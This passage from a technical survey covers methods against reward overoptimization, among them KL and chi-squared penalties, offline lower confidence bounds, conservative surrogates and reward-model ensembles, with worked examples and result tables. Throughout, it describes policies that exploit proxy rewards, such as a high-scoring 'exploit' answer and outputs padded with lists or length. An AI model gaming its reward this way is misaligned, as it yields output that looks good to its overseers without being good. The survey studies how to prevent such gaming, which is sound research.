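The last part is the proxy's error on the policy that the algorithm chooses, and it shows why the penalty works. That error is at most ε times the square root of the chosen policy's coverage. The penalty is proportional to the coverage itself, so as coverage increases, the penalty eventually grows faster than the bound on the error. The error minus the penalty therefore never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the available policies are from the reference policy.

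Setting β = ε/√*C* balances the parts and makes the regret proportional to ε√*C*, the best possible rate. If ε is 0.01 and coverage stays fixed, the rate is 0.01, compared with 0.01^(2/3) ≈ 0.046 for best-of-N. In the running example, where ε is 0.1, each part is about 0.32, while the actual regret is 0.12.

Drawing more answers doesn't weaken this guarantee. In InferenceTimePessimism, β fixes the target policy and a larger N only approximates it more accurately, whereas in best-of-N a larger N moves the policy toward full optimization. Results can still get worse as N grows if a small N happened to beat the guarantee, but they can't fall below the guaranteed level once N is large enough. The required N is roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from a KL-penalized policy in the same way can take about e^(1/β) draws, which is tens of trillions at β = 0.032.

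The experiments compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192, using the best β for each case. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy relative to a single answer from the same model.

| Model and task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, grade-school math | OASST (weakest) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Mistral-7B, grade-school math | OASST (weakest) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
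| Mistral-7B, harder math | OASST (weakest) | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, grade-school math | ARMO (largest) | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, harder math | ARMO (largest) | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The penalty prevented losses with the weakest reward model but reduced the gains with the largest. Many of the differences across all the experiments were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192. Best-of-N did about as well with a well-chosen N, which fits the earlier result that best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

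### Tasks with many steps

When an agent takes many actions in a row, the designer has to decide how to measure its distance from the reference policy. RLHF systems compare the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations the agent gets into.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the small differences add up, and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

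A penalty on occupancy can. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measure each gain relative to the reference policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence))

The bound uses the full chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. To maximize its right-hand side, the designer subtracts a penalty from the proxy return. The penalty is the square root of the divergence, multiplied by √(1 − *r*²) and by the proxy's standard deviation, so it is weaker when the correlation is stronger. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, but an improvement isn't guaranteed.

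In the running example, *r* is 0.88. The best policy under this objective returns the good answer 86% of the time and the exploit 14% of the time. It guarantees a true average of at least 0.55 and achieves 0.68. But the designer has to estimate *r* from trusted labels. If the labeled sample contains no exploit, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the policy always returns the exploit.

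An agent's occupancy measure is hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the density ratio, then use that estimate to lower the reward for unusual behavior. They tested this in five environments, and the table shows the median true reward over five runs in each.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on action probabilities | Chi-squared on occupancy |
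|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The occupancy penalty helped most with blood sugar, where it recovered over half of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward (−43.4). In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward reached −2.65, so even the successful penalties gave less than half of the possible improvement. The chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, so its occupancy and action penalties are the same, and the last row compares only chi-squared with KL. The difference between those two is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

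These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. A designer usually can't do that, although the occupancy and chi-squared penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Good answers that are also unusual

Every penalty in this section depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether the proxy is wrong about it. Suppose the reference policy produces a brilliant answer one time in a million, and the proxy correctly gives it a score of 1. In the running example, optimizing with the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.032 would raise its probability to only about 15 in a million, so the designer would almost never see it.

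Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also limit superhuman ability, and they aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman". Huang and colleagues also note that InferenceTimePessimism may be too conservative when the proxy underrates good answers.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty. One of its examples used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. Such rewards may have fewer exploitable errors than a learned reward model, so that success doesn't show that RLHF can do without a penalty.

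Some developers loosen the restriction gradually by replacing the reference policy with the current model at intervals during training. In theory, *k* rounds of training with penalty β lead to the same policy as one round with β/*k*, because the exponential weights multiply. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which resetting the reference policy gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β. The formula for the optimal policy can't explain this difference, so the path training takes must also matter. Resets don't restore the original guarantee, since each one moves the reference policy further from the answers on which the designer checked the proxy. To allow unusual answers that the proxy scores accurately, the designer needs a penalty that depends on how uncertain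 the proxy is about each answer.

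## Lower confidence bounds when no new data can be collected

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed, and some estimates are based on far more data than others. Many methods therefore penalize an option more when less data supports its estimate.

The simplest version applies to a single choice. For each option, the designer averages the available measurements and subtracts a margin of *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of measurements of that option and *c* is a constant. The result is a lower confidence bound, and the designer picks the option with the highest one. The margin is proportional to 1/√*n* because the typical random error in an average is too.

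In the running example, suppose the designer has one noisy label of true value for each of 100 answers from the reference policy: 50 poor, 39 fair, 10 good and 1 exploit. The average labels for the first three kinds equal their true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The exploit is worth 0, but its only label is 1.0 because of random error. The lower bound is 1.0 − *c* for the exploit and 0.8 − 0.32*c* for the good answer, so the good answer has the higher bound once *c* exceeds about 0.29.

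| Value of *c* | Answer chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Exploit | 0 |
| 0.29 to 1.92 | Good | 0.8 |
| 1.92 to 16 | Fair | 0.5 |
| Above 16 | Poor | 0.2 |

With a very large margin the estimates stop mattering, and the rule picks whichever option has the most data.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard formula for the constant, *c* = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2), where *k* is the number of options and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the margins is too small. The formula is valid for labels between 0 and 1 and for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With four options and δ = 1%, *c* is 1.83 and the rule picks the good answer. Requiring 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.1%) raises *c* to 2.12, and the rule then picks a fair answer.

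### Why one well-measured option is enough

The guarantee for this rule has a very short proof. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Then:

1. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound.
2. That bound is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, or the rule would have chosen the best option.
3. The best option's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value, because the estimate can be one margin too low and the rule subtracts another.

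So the regret is at most twice the margin of the best option. Xiao and colleagues give this argument in a footnote and believe it was already folklore. The bound doesn't depend on the margins of the other options, so it holds however badly the dataset covers them.

In the running example the bound is 2 × 1.83/√10 ≈ 1.16, which is useless because regret can't exceed 0.8. With 1,000 labels for good answers instead of 10, the bound would be 0.12.

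Without a margin, poorly measured options can cause serious regret even when the best option has plenty of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a case where the best option always pays 0.5 and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears in the dataset only once and paid 1 that time, it has the highest average. They prove that picking the option with the highest average can lead to an expected regret of nearly 0.3 for arbitrarily large datasets, even when over 90% of the data comes from the best option.

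### Decisions in sequence

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, an overestimate at a late step also distorts the choices before it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, deal with this by subtracting a margin at every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the end of the task:

1. Set the value of everything after the final step to zero.
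2. For each state and action at the current step, use the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
3. Subtract a margin that covers the error in this estimate.
4. If the result is negative, raise it to zero. If it is more than the remaining steps could possibly pay, lower it to that maximum.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value.
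6. Move back one step and repeat from 2.

Agents that can collect new data often add such a margin, which encourages them to try actions they know little about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that offline algorithms subtract the margin instead because they can't investigate an uncertain action. As a result, they avoid regions that the data covers poorly, even if the true value there is high.

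If the margins are large enough everywhere, the regret of pessimistic value iteration is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path, averaged over chance events. For example, if the best treatment plan has three steps with margins of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the regret is at most 0.4, even if the records contain nothing about any other treatment.

The margins prevent the algorithm from overrating the policy it chooses, so regret can come only from underrating the best policy.

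When there are too many states to count visits to each, Jin and colleagues describe each state-action pair by *d* features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The margin is then small wherever the dataset has many examples with similar features. If the data covers the best policy's path, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of recorded runs. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor that depends on *d* and the number of steps.

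The size of the margin matters a lot in practice. A margin based only on counts has to allow for the largest possible swing in future reward. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends using the variance in the data instead. If future reward can range from 0 to 20 but has a standard deviation of 2, the main part of the variance-based margin is about a tenth as large.

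### From expert data to broad data

Some datasets record experts at work, and an algorithm can learn from these by imitation alone. Others contain a broad mixture of good and bad behaviour, and the algorithm has to tell the two apart. The designer often doesn't know which kind of dataset they have.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure the difference with a number *C*, the highest density ratio between the best policy and the data. *C* is 1 when all the data comes from the best policy, and rises as more of the data comes from other behaviour. For a single choice among options, the lower-bound rule's regret is at most around √(*C*/*N*) with a dataset of size *N*. No rule can do substantially better when *C* is 2 or more.

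When *C* is below 2, the best option makes up more than half of the data, so the regret from picking the most common option shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. The same method fails when *C* is above 2. In the running example, where *C* is 10, it picks a poor answer. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the margin makes the lower-bound rule optimal in both cases.

The rule does better when there are several situations. With *S* situations, its regret is at most around √(*S*(*C* − 1)/*N*) + *S*/*N*, which is the best possible rate for every *C*. With 10 situations and 10,000 records, that is about 0.001 for pure expert data and 0.033 for *C* = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The designer doesn't need to know *C*, because the same margin works across the whole range. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that this also holds for sequences of decisions, and they proved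 it for most values of *C*.

### The case for caution

Despite these guarantees, pessimism does no better in the worst case than adding the margin or leaving it out. Xiao and colleagues found that all three rules have a worst-case regret of about 1/√*n*, up to logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of measurements of the least measured option. No rule can determine whether that option is the best one or a terrible one. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise predicts no major worst-case advantage from pessimism.

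The rules do differ on particular problems. The pessimistic rule, which subtracts the margin, works well when at least one good option has plenty of data. The optimistic rule, which adds it, works well when all the bad options have plenty of data, because a little-known option with a high score is then probably good. If the data covers only bad options, the optimistic rule will correctly pick something else, while the pessimistic rule will stick with a bad option.

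It is easier to get data on one good option than on every bad one. Xiao and colleagues consider a dataset where a randomly chosen set of options has unlimited data and the rest have one measurement each. With ten options, five of which have unlimited data, pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, it is only guaranteed a better bound in at least half of cases. Their simulations showed the same pattern in actual regret.

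They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem where another rule that is equally good in the worst case has far lower regret, and the ratio of their regrets grows without limit as the dataset grows.

To justify pessimism, they divide a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. Regret therefore counts for little when the data contains little information about the best option, and for much more when it contains a lot. Pessimism is optimal by this measure, up to a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion is sensible for records of competent work, such as good doctors' records, which usually contain many examples of the better options. It is harder to defend for data from an incompetent source.

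Pessimism can also lower the average result. Suppose the designer in the running example collected the 100 labels many times, always with the same number of each kind and with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Taking the highest average would pick the exploit about 6% of the time, and the average true value of the picks would be 0.74. With *c* = 1.83, the rule would almost never pick the exploit, but it would pick a fair answer nearly half the time, and the average would fall to 0.66. A margin with *c* = 0.5 would do slightly better than either, at 0.76. The standard formula protects against rare disasters, so it makes most sense when a disaster is much worse than a mediocre result.

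If the designer has a probability distribution over possible true objectives and only wants low regret on average, they don't need a margin. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the best policy in this case is to pick the action with the highest expected reward given the data.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimistic algorithms sometimes succeed even when the reward is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on standard robotics datasets. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than the policy that collected the data, and occasionally better than policies trained on the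 true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although nothing in the rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's pessimism combined with the contents of the dataset. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to anything the dataset doesn't cover, so it tries to stay in familiar states for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. In the hopper data, recordings end when the robot falls, so the agent has to keep hopping to stay in familiar states. For the runs with wrong rewards, they also deleted the final moments of those recordings, which left the agent with no data about falling.

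They demonstrate the effect on a small grid with a key, which is the goal, and some lava. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key under each of the three wrong rewards. An agent that only imitated the data did not, because a series of individually familiar moves can still lead somewhere unfamiliar.

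The effect disappears when an agent can stay in familiar states without behaving well. In the datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Results were also worse on datasets that mixed many policies, because agents had more ways to stay within the data. A more varied dataset can therefore make an agent more vulnerable to a bad reward, although it also raises the best performance possible with a good one.

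The running example shows how much the lower-bound rule depends on the data. If every label were zero, the rule would pick the answer with the smallest margin, which is the most common one. That answer is worth 0.2, less than the reference policy's average of 0.375. If the reference policy had mostly given good answers, the same useless labels would have led the rule to an answer worth 0.8.

Designers can use this effect deliberately. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and then ran ordinary offline algorithms on the remaining data. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized safety methods, except on one group of tasks where the other methods also did poorly. Li and colleagues also recommend training on wrong rewards as a check. If an agent does just as well with a reward of zero, its performance comes from the data and is weak evidence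 about the reward or the algorithm.

### Errors that the margin misses

The margin covers error from having few samples, but not error that is the same in every sample. Jin and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function, so it doesn't apply when the rewards are systematically wrong.

Suppose the exploit in the running example fools the labelers every time, so they always label it 1.0. With 100 labels and *c* = 1.83, the rule still picks the good answer, because only one of the labels is for an exploit. With 4,000 labels, 40 are for exploits. The exploit's lower bound is now 0.711 and the good answer's is 0.709, so the rule picks the exploit. More data made the result worse because it reduced the uncertainty that had kept the exploit's lower bound below the good answer's.

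Collecting more medical records doesn't remove the bias from unrecorded differences between patients. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when the rewards come from a model of people's choices, the margin subtracted from the estimate must also cover that model's error.

### Designing proteins, materials and robots

Engineers who design proteins or materials often have a dataset of past measurements and can't collect more. Each design usually appears only once, so they can't calculate a margin from counts. Instead, they can train the surrogate to give low predictions for designs unlike those in the dataset.

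Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by attacking the surrogate while training it. They start from a measured design and take 50 steps of gradient ascent, changing the design a little each time in the direction that most increases the prediction. The resulting design is one that the surrogate may be overrating. They then adjust the surrogate to minimize

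squared error on the measurements + α × (average prediction on the attacked designs − average prediction on the measured designs)

and repeat. The second part pushes down predictions that an optimizer could exploit. It also pushes up predictions on the measured designs, so that the surrogate doesn't become too low everywhere.

The right α depends on the scale of the measurements, so the researchers instead limit how far the average prediction on attacked designs may exceed the average on measured ones. After rescaling the data, they use a limit of 0.5 for every task with continuous variables and 2.0 for every task with discrete ones.

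The final search starts from the best measured design and takes 50 ascent steps, the same number as in training, so it stays in the region where the surrogate was trained to make conservative predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the surrogate doesn't overestimate the designs found this way *on average*. The proof assumes an idealized model of neural networks and a smooth true objective, and the surrogate could still overestimate any individual design.

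Choosing the number of steps is otherwise difficult because nobody can measure the intermediate designs. In tests where the researchers could see the true values, designs from the conservative surrogate stayed good as the number of steps varied, while those from an ordinary surrogate were less stable. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem because the designer can't run each intermediate policy to decide when to stop training. Researchers commonly train for a fixed number of steps and keep the final policy, as Li and colleagues did. Pessimistic value iteration doesn't require choosing a stopping point because it finishes after one backward pass through the task.

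On seven benchmark tasks, Trabucco and colleagues generated 128 designs with each method and scored the best of them. Their method had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates. It was also the only method to beat the best measured design on every task. Scoring the best of 128 is reasonable for a lab that can test 128 candidates at the end, but it doesn't show how many of the others failed, so the results are much less reassuring for an engineer who can build only one design.

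### Smoother surrogates and better rankings

Conservative training lowers the surrogate's predictions only at points that a few ascent steps from the data can reach. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this as too narrow and proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on the search method. The penalty is on the surrogate's *sharpness*, which is how much its average prediction can change when its parameters change slightly. If a small change in the parameters would turn the surrogate into the true objective, and small changes barely affect its predictions, then its predictions must already be nearly right.

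They added the penalty to 11 existing methods on four tasks. It improved the score in 35 of the 44 cases, by an average of 1.9 percentage points and at most 9.6, and lowered it in four. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. For conservative models, the penalty helped slightly on two robot tasks and hurt slightly on two DNA tasks. Sharpness concerns the *average* prediction, so a surrogate with low sharpness could still be badly wrong about the few designs an optimizer would choose.

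*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a surrogate should be trained to rank the best designs above the rest rather than to predict values accurately, because an optimizer only needs that ranking. A surrogate trained for accuracy uses much of its capacity on bad designs, and small errors can still reverse the ranking of designs with similar values. The paper's method trains the surrogate mainly on pairs of one design from the top 20% of the data and one from the rest.

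The table shows the best of 128 designs on three tasks. Two involve choosing the body shape of a walking robot (Ant and D'Kitty), and the third involves finding an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein. The gradient ascent results come from Trabucco and colleagues, the two conservative rows from Dao and colleagues, and the ranking results from Lyu and colleagues. Because the results come from different papers, small differences between them mean little.

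| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.439 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary surrogate | 0.293 | 0.874 | 0.977 |
| Conservative model | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| Conservative model with sharpness penalty | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.952 |
| Ranking, all designs | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.982 |
| Ranking, focused on the top 20% | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.988 |

On Ant, ordinary gradient ascent ended up well below the best measured design. On the DNA task it beat the conservative model, perhaps because there are only 65,536 possible sequences, so the search can't go very far wrong.

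Lyu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the ranking error, and the bound grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions when this distance is large. The bound doesn't prove this, because the actual error could be far below it. But in their tests on a standard two-variable function, the ranking error did rise with distance for every method they tried.

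Good ranking also doesn't remove the need for caution, since the proxy in the running example ranks nearly every pair correctly but puts the exploit first. Lyu and colleagues leave cautious versions of their method to future work, and suggest that in high-risk settings it may be better for an optimizer to propose no design when there is too little evidence.

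## Lower confidence bounds on reward models

The margins in the previous section depended on how many times the designer had measured each option. A reward model scores answers that nobody has written before, so nearly every count would be zero. It can still give a useful score because new answers share features with the answers it was trained on. To set a margin, the designer has to work out how well the training data covers an answer's features, or find some other sign that the score is unreliable.

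### Why the fitted reward can mislead

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a simplified reward model. A pretrained language model with its last layer removed turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. They assume that labelers comparing answers A and B prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)), which is the standard Bradley–Terry model. Developers usually pick the weights that make the observed preferences most likely.

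Zhu and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong however much data there is. Two features of an answer affect its true reward in the example. One, which we can call a false claim, lowers the reward by 1, and the other, which we can call a helpful illustration, raises it by 0.1. The best answer has the illustration and no false claim.

All but one of the *n* comparisons are between two answers that both contain the false claim, one with the illustration and one without. They provide a lot of information about the illustration but none about the false claim. The remaining comparison is between an answer with only the false claim and an answer with neither feature. The labeler prefers the false claim 27% of the time, and when that happens, the fitted model typically gives false claims a positive weight. The optimizer then picks an answer that contains one and loses at least 1 point.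 Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every *n* above 1.

A margin solves this problem. Write φ for an answer's features and *S* for the sum, over all comparisons, of *xx*ᵀ, where *x* is the difference between the two answers' features. The margin is

*c* × √(φᵀ*S*⁻¹φ)

In the example, each comparison varies only one feature. For an answer with a single feature, the margin is therefore *c* divided by the square root of the number of comparisons that varied that feature. Of the 10,001 comparisons, one varied the false claim and 10,000 varied the illustration, so their margins are *c* and *c*/100. The familiar 1/√*n* margin still works, but *n* is now the number of comparisons that varied the feature instead of the number of measurements of the answer.

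With *d* features, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times √(*d*/*n*) times a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's features, leaving out a term for the confidence level. As before, the bound doesn't require good coverage of any other policy. When the best policy is well covered, no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because labelers who almost always prefer A to B reveal little about how much better A is.

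Comparisons also reveal only differences between rewards, so the designer has to measure features relative to some baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the baseline.

The guarantee requires the features to stay fixed, but developers often train the whole network. The bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for nonlinear rewards includes an error that remains even with unlimited data, and they leave open whether it can be removed. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. If an exploit and a good answer have the same features, the rule gives them the same score and margin.

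### Confidence intervals for best-of-N

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) apply the same idea to best-of-N. They calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward and return the answer with the highest lower bound. Their model allows some labelers to be more reliable than others, which widens the intervals. The regret bound shrinks as 1/√*n* and depends on how well the data covers the best answers.

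They took 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 labelers in 75 countries and trained the reward model on 80% of them. The intervals were wide. In one example, two answers had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183.

They then chose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the choices with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Using the lower limit raised the score of ordinary best-of-N by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across four variants of best-of-N and five values of N, it helped in 17 of 20 comparisons.

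But pessimism didn't prevent the decline at large N. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the score fell from 294.7 to 244.3 for ordinary best-of-N and from 299.8 to 249.7 for the pessimistic version. The intervals cover only the error from the limited number of comparisons, so most of the decline probably came from something else, such as features that don't capture what makes an answer good.

### Pessimism without a reward model

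Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, can fail in the same way as the fitted reward above. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a bad answer can mislead DPO and several related methods, even when the data covers the good answers well. The paper counts χPO, the method with a chi-squared penalty, among these methods and concludes that staying close to the initial model is not pessimistic enough. χPO's guarantee assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy.

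That assumption often fails, because developers train small models on comparisons between answers from larger ones. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that doesn't require it:

1. Split the comparisons into equal parts and train a separate policy on each part, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO.
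2. Give each answer a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on the same scale.
3. Return answers in proportion to their weights.

Suppose one policy gives the good answer 60% of the time and the exploit 40%, while another gives them 90% and 10% of the time. If we ignore the correction, the weights are 0.6 and 0.1, so PEPO returns the exploit 14% of the time. PEPO draws an answer from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the answer's weight divided by the probability that policy gives it. It repeats this until it accepts an answer, so it doesn't have to add up the weights of all possible answers. In this example, it accepts 70% of draws, but it needs many more draws when the policies have little in common.

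For problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove a regret guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the comparison policy. Splitting the data into more parts makes the policies' errors more independent but leaves less data to train each policy, so the best number of parts is the smallest that still guarantees pessimism. In their experiments, PEPO consistently outperformed DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

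### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. (One formula connects all three, as the section on Bayesian decision rules explains.)

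In the running example, suppose five reward models give the same score to every answer except the exploit. All five score the good answer at 0.8, so a rule avoids the exploit only if it scores the exploit below 0.8.

| Rule | Exploit's score if four models give it 1.0 and one gives it 0.3 | Exploit's score if all five give it 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.82 | 1.0 |
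| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The variance rule fails in the middle column because variance grows with the square of the scale. If the models scored answers from 0 to 10 instead, the same rule would give the exploit 4.7 and the good answer 8. A designer who copies λ from a paper should therefore check the scale of the scores. No rule helps in the last column because there is no disagreement to penalize.

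Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels, since human labelers often disagree. With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization up to N = 12,500. Using the mean did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, since one model's very high score can raise it.

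In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of the same 16 more than half of the time.

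Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles of models with different pretraining therefore worked better, though they required much more compute. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, best-of-N beat the initial policy in 85.3% of comparisons when it used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% when it used an ensemble with different pretraining. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other rules.

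The reward models' scores also have to be comparable before we take the minimum. Preference data can't be used to detect whether a model scores every answer to a prompt 3 points too low, because the differences between answers stay the same. If one model does this, the minimum will usually be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

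They then found five changes in the policies' outputs that even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent. A policy trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

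Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by how ensembles extrapolate. The models disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they can all be wrong in the same direction. Optimization moves the policy toward outputs where this happens. When all the models make the same mistake, 20 are no better than one. If each model independently had an 80% chance of missing an exploit, at least one of five would catch it 67% of the time, and at least one of 20 would catch it 99% of the time.

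How researchers measure quality may explain part of the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on the gold model's labels, so any mistake the reward models copied from the gold model would count as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did.

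Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need but has not solved this problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the best policy for the models' average reward. If the models share a bias, their average reward has it too, so adding models removes only their independent errors.

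### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with only one reward model. Their method, called caution, has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the language model. The experiments used up to 5,000 answers to grade-school math questions, with no labels.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record the output of an intermediate layer. These are the reward model's internal features.
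3. Train a small second network to predict those features.
4. When choosing among N new answers, subtract a penalty from each reward score. The penalty is proportional to the second network's squared prediction error.

The second network should predict well on answers like those in its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. Exploring agents often use the same signal as a bonus instead of a penalty, to reward reaching states where the prediction fails. In the running example, the penalty works if it is more than 0.2 larger for the exploit than for the good answer.

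Yu, Wu and Block tested caution on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N up to 512. The table shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
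| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

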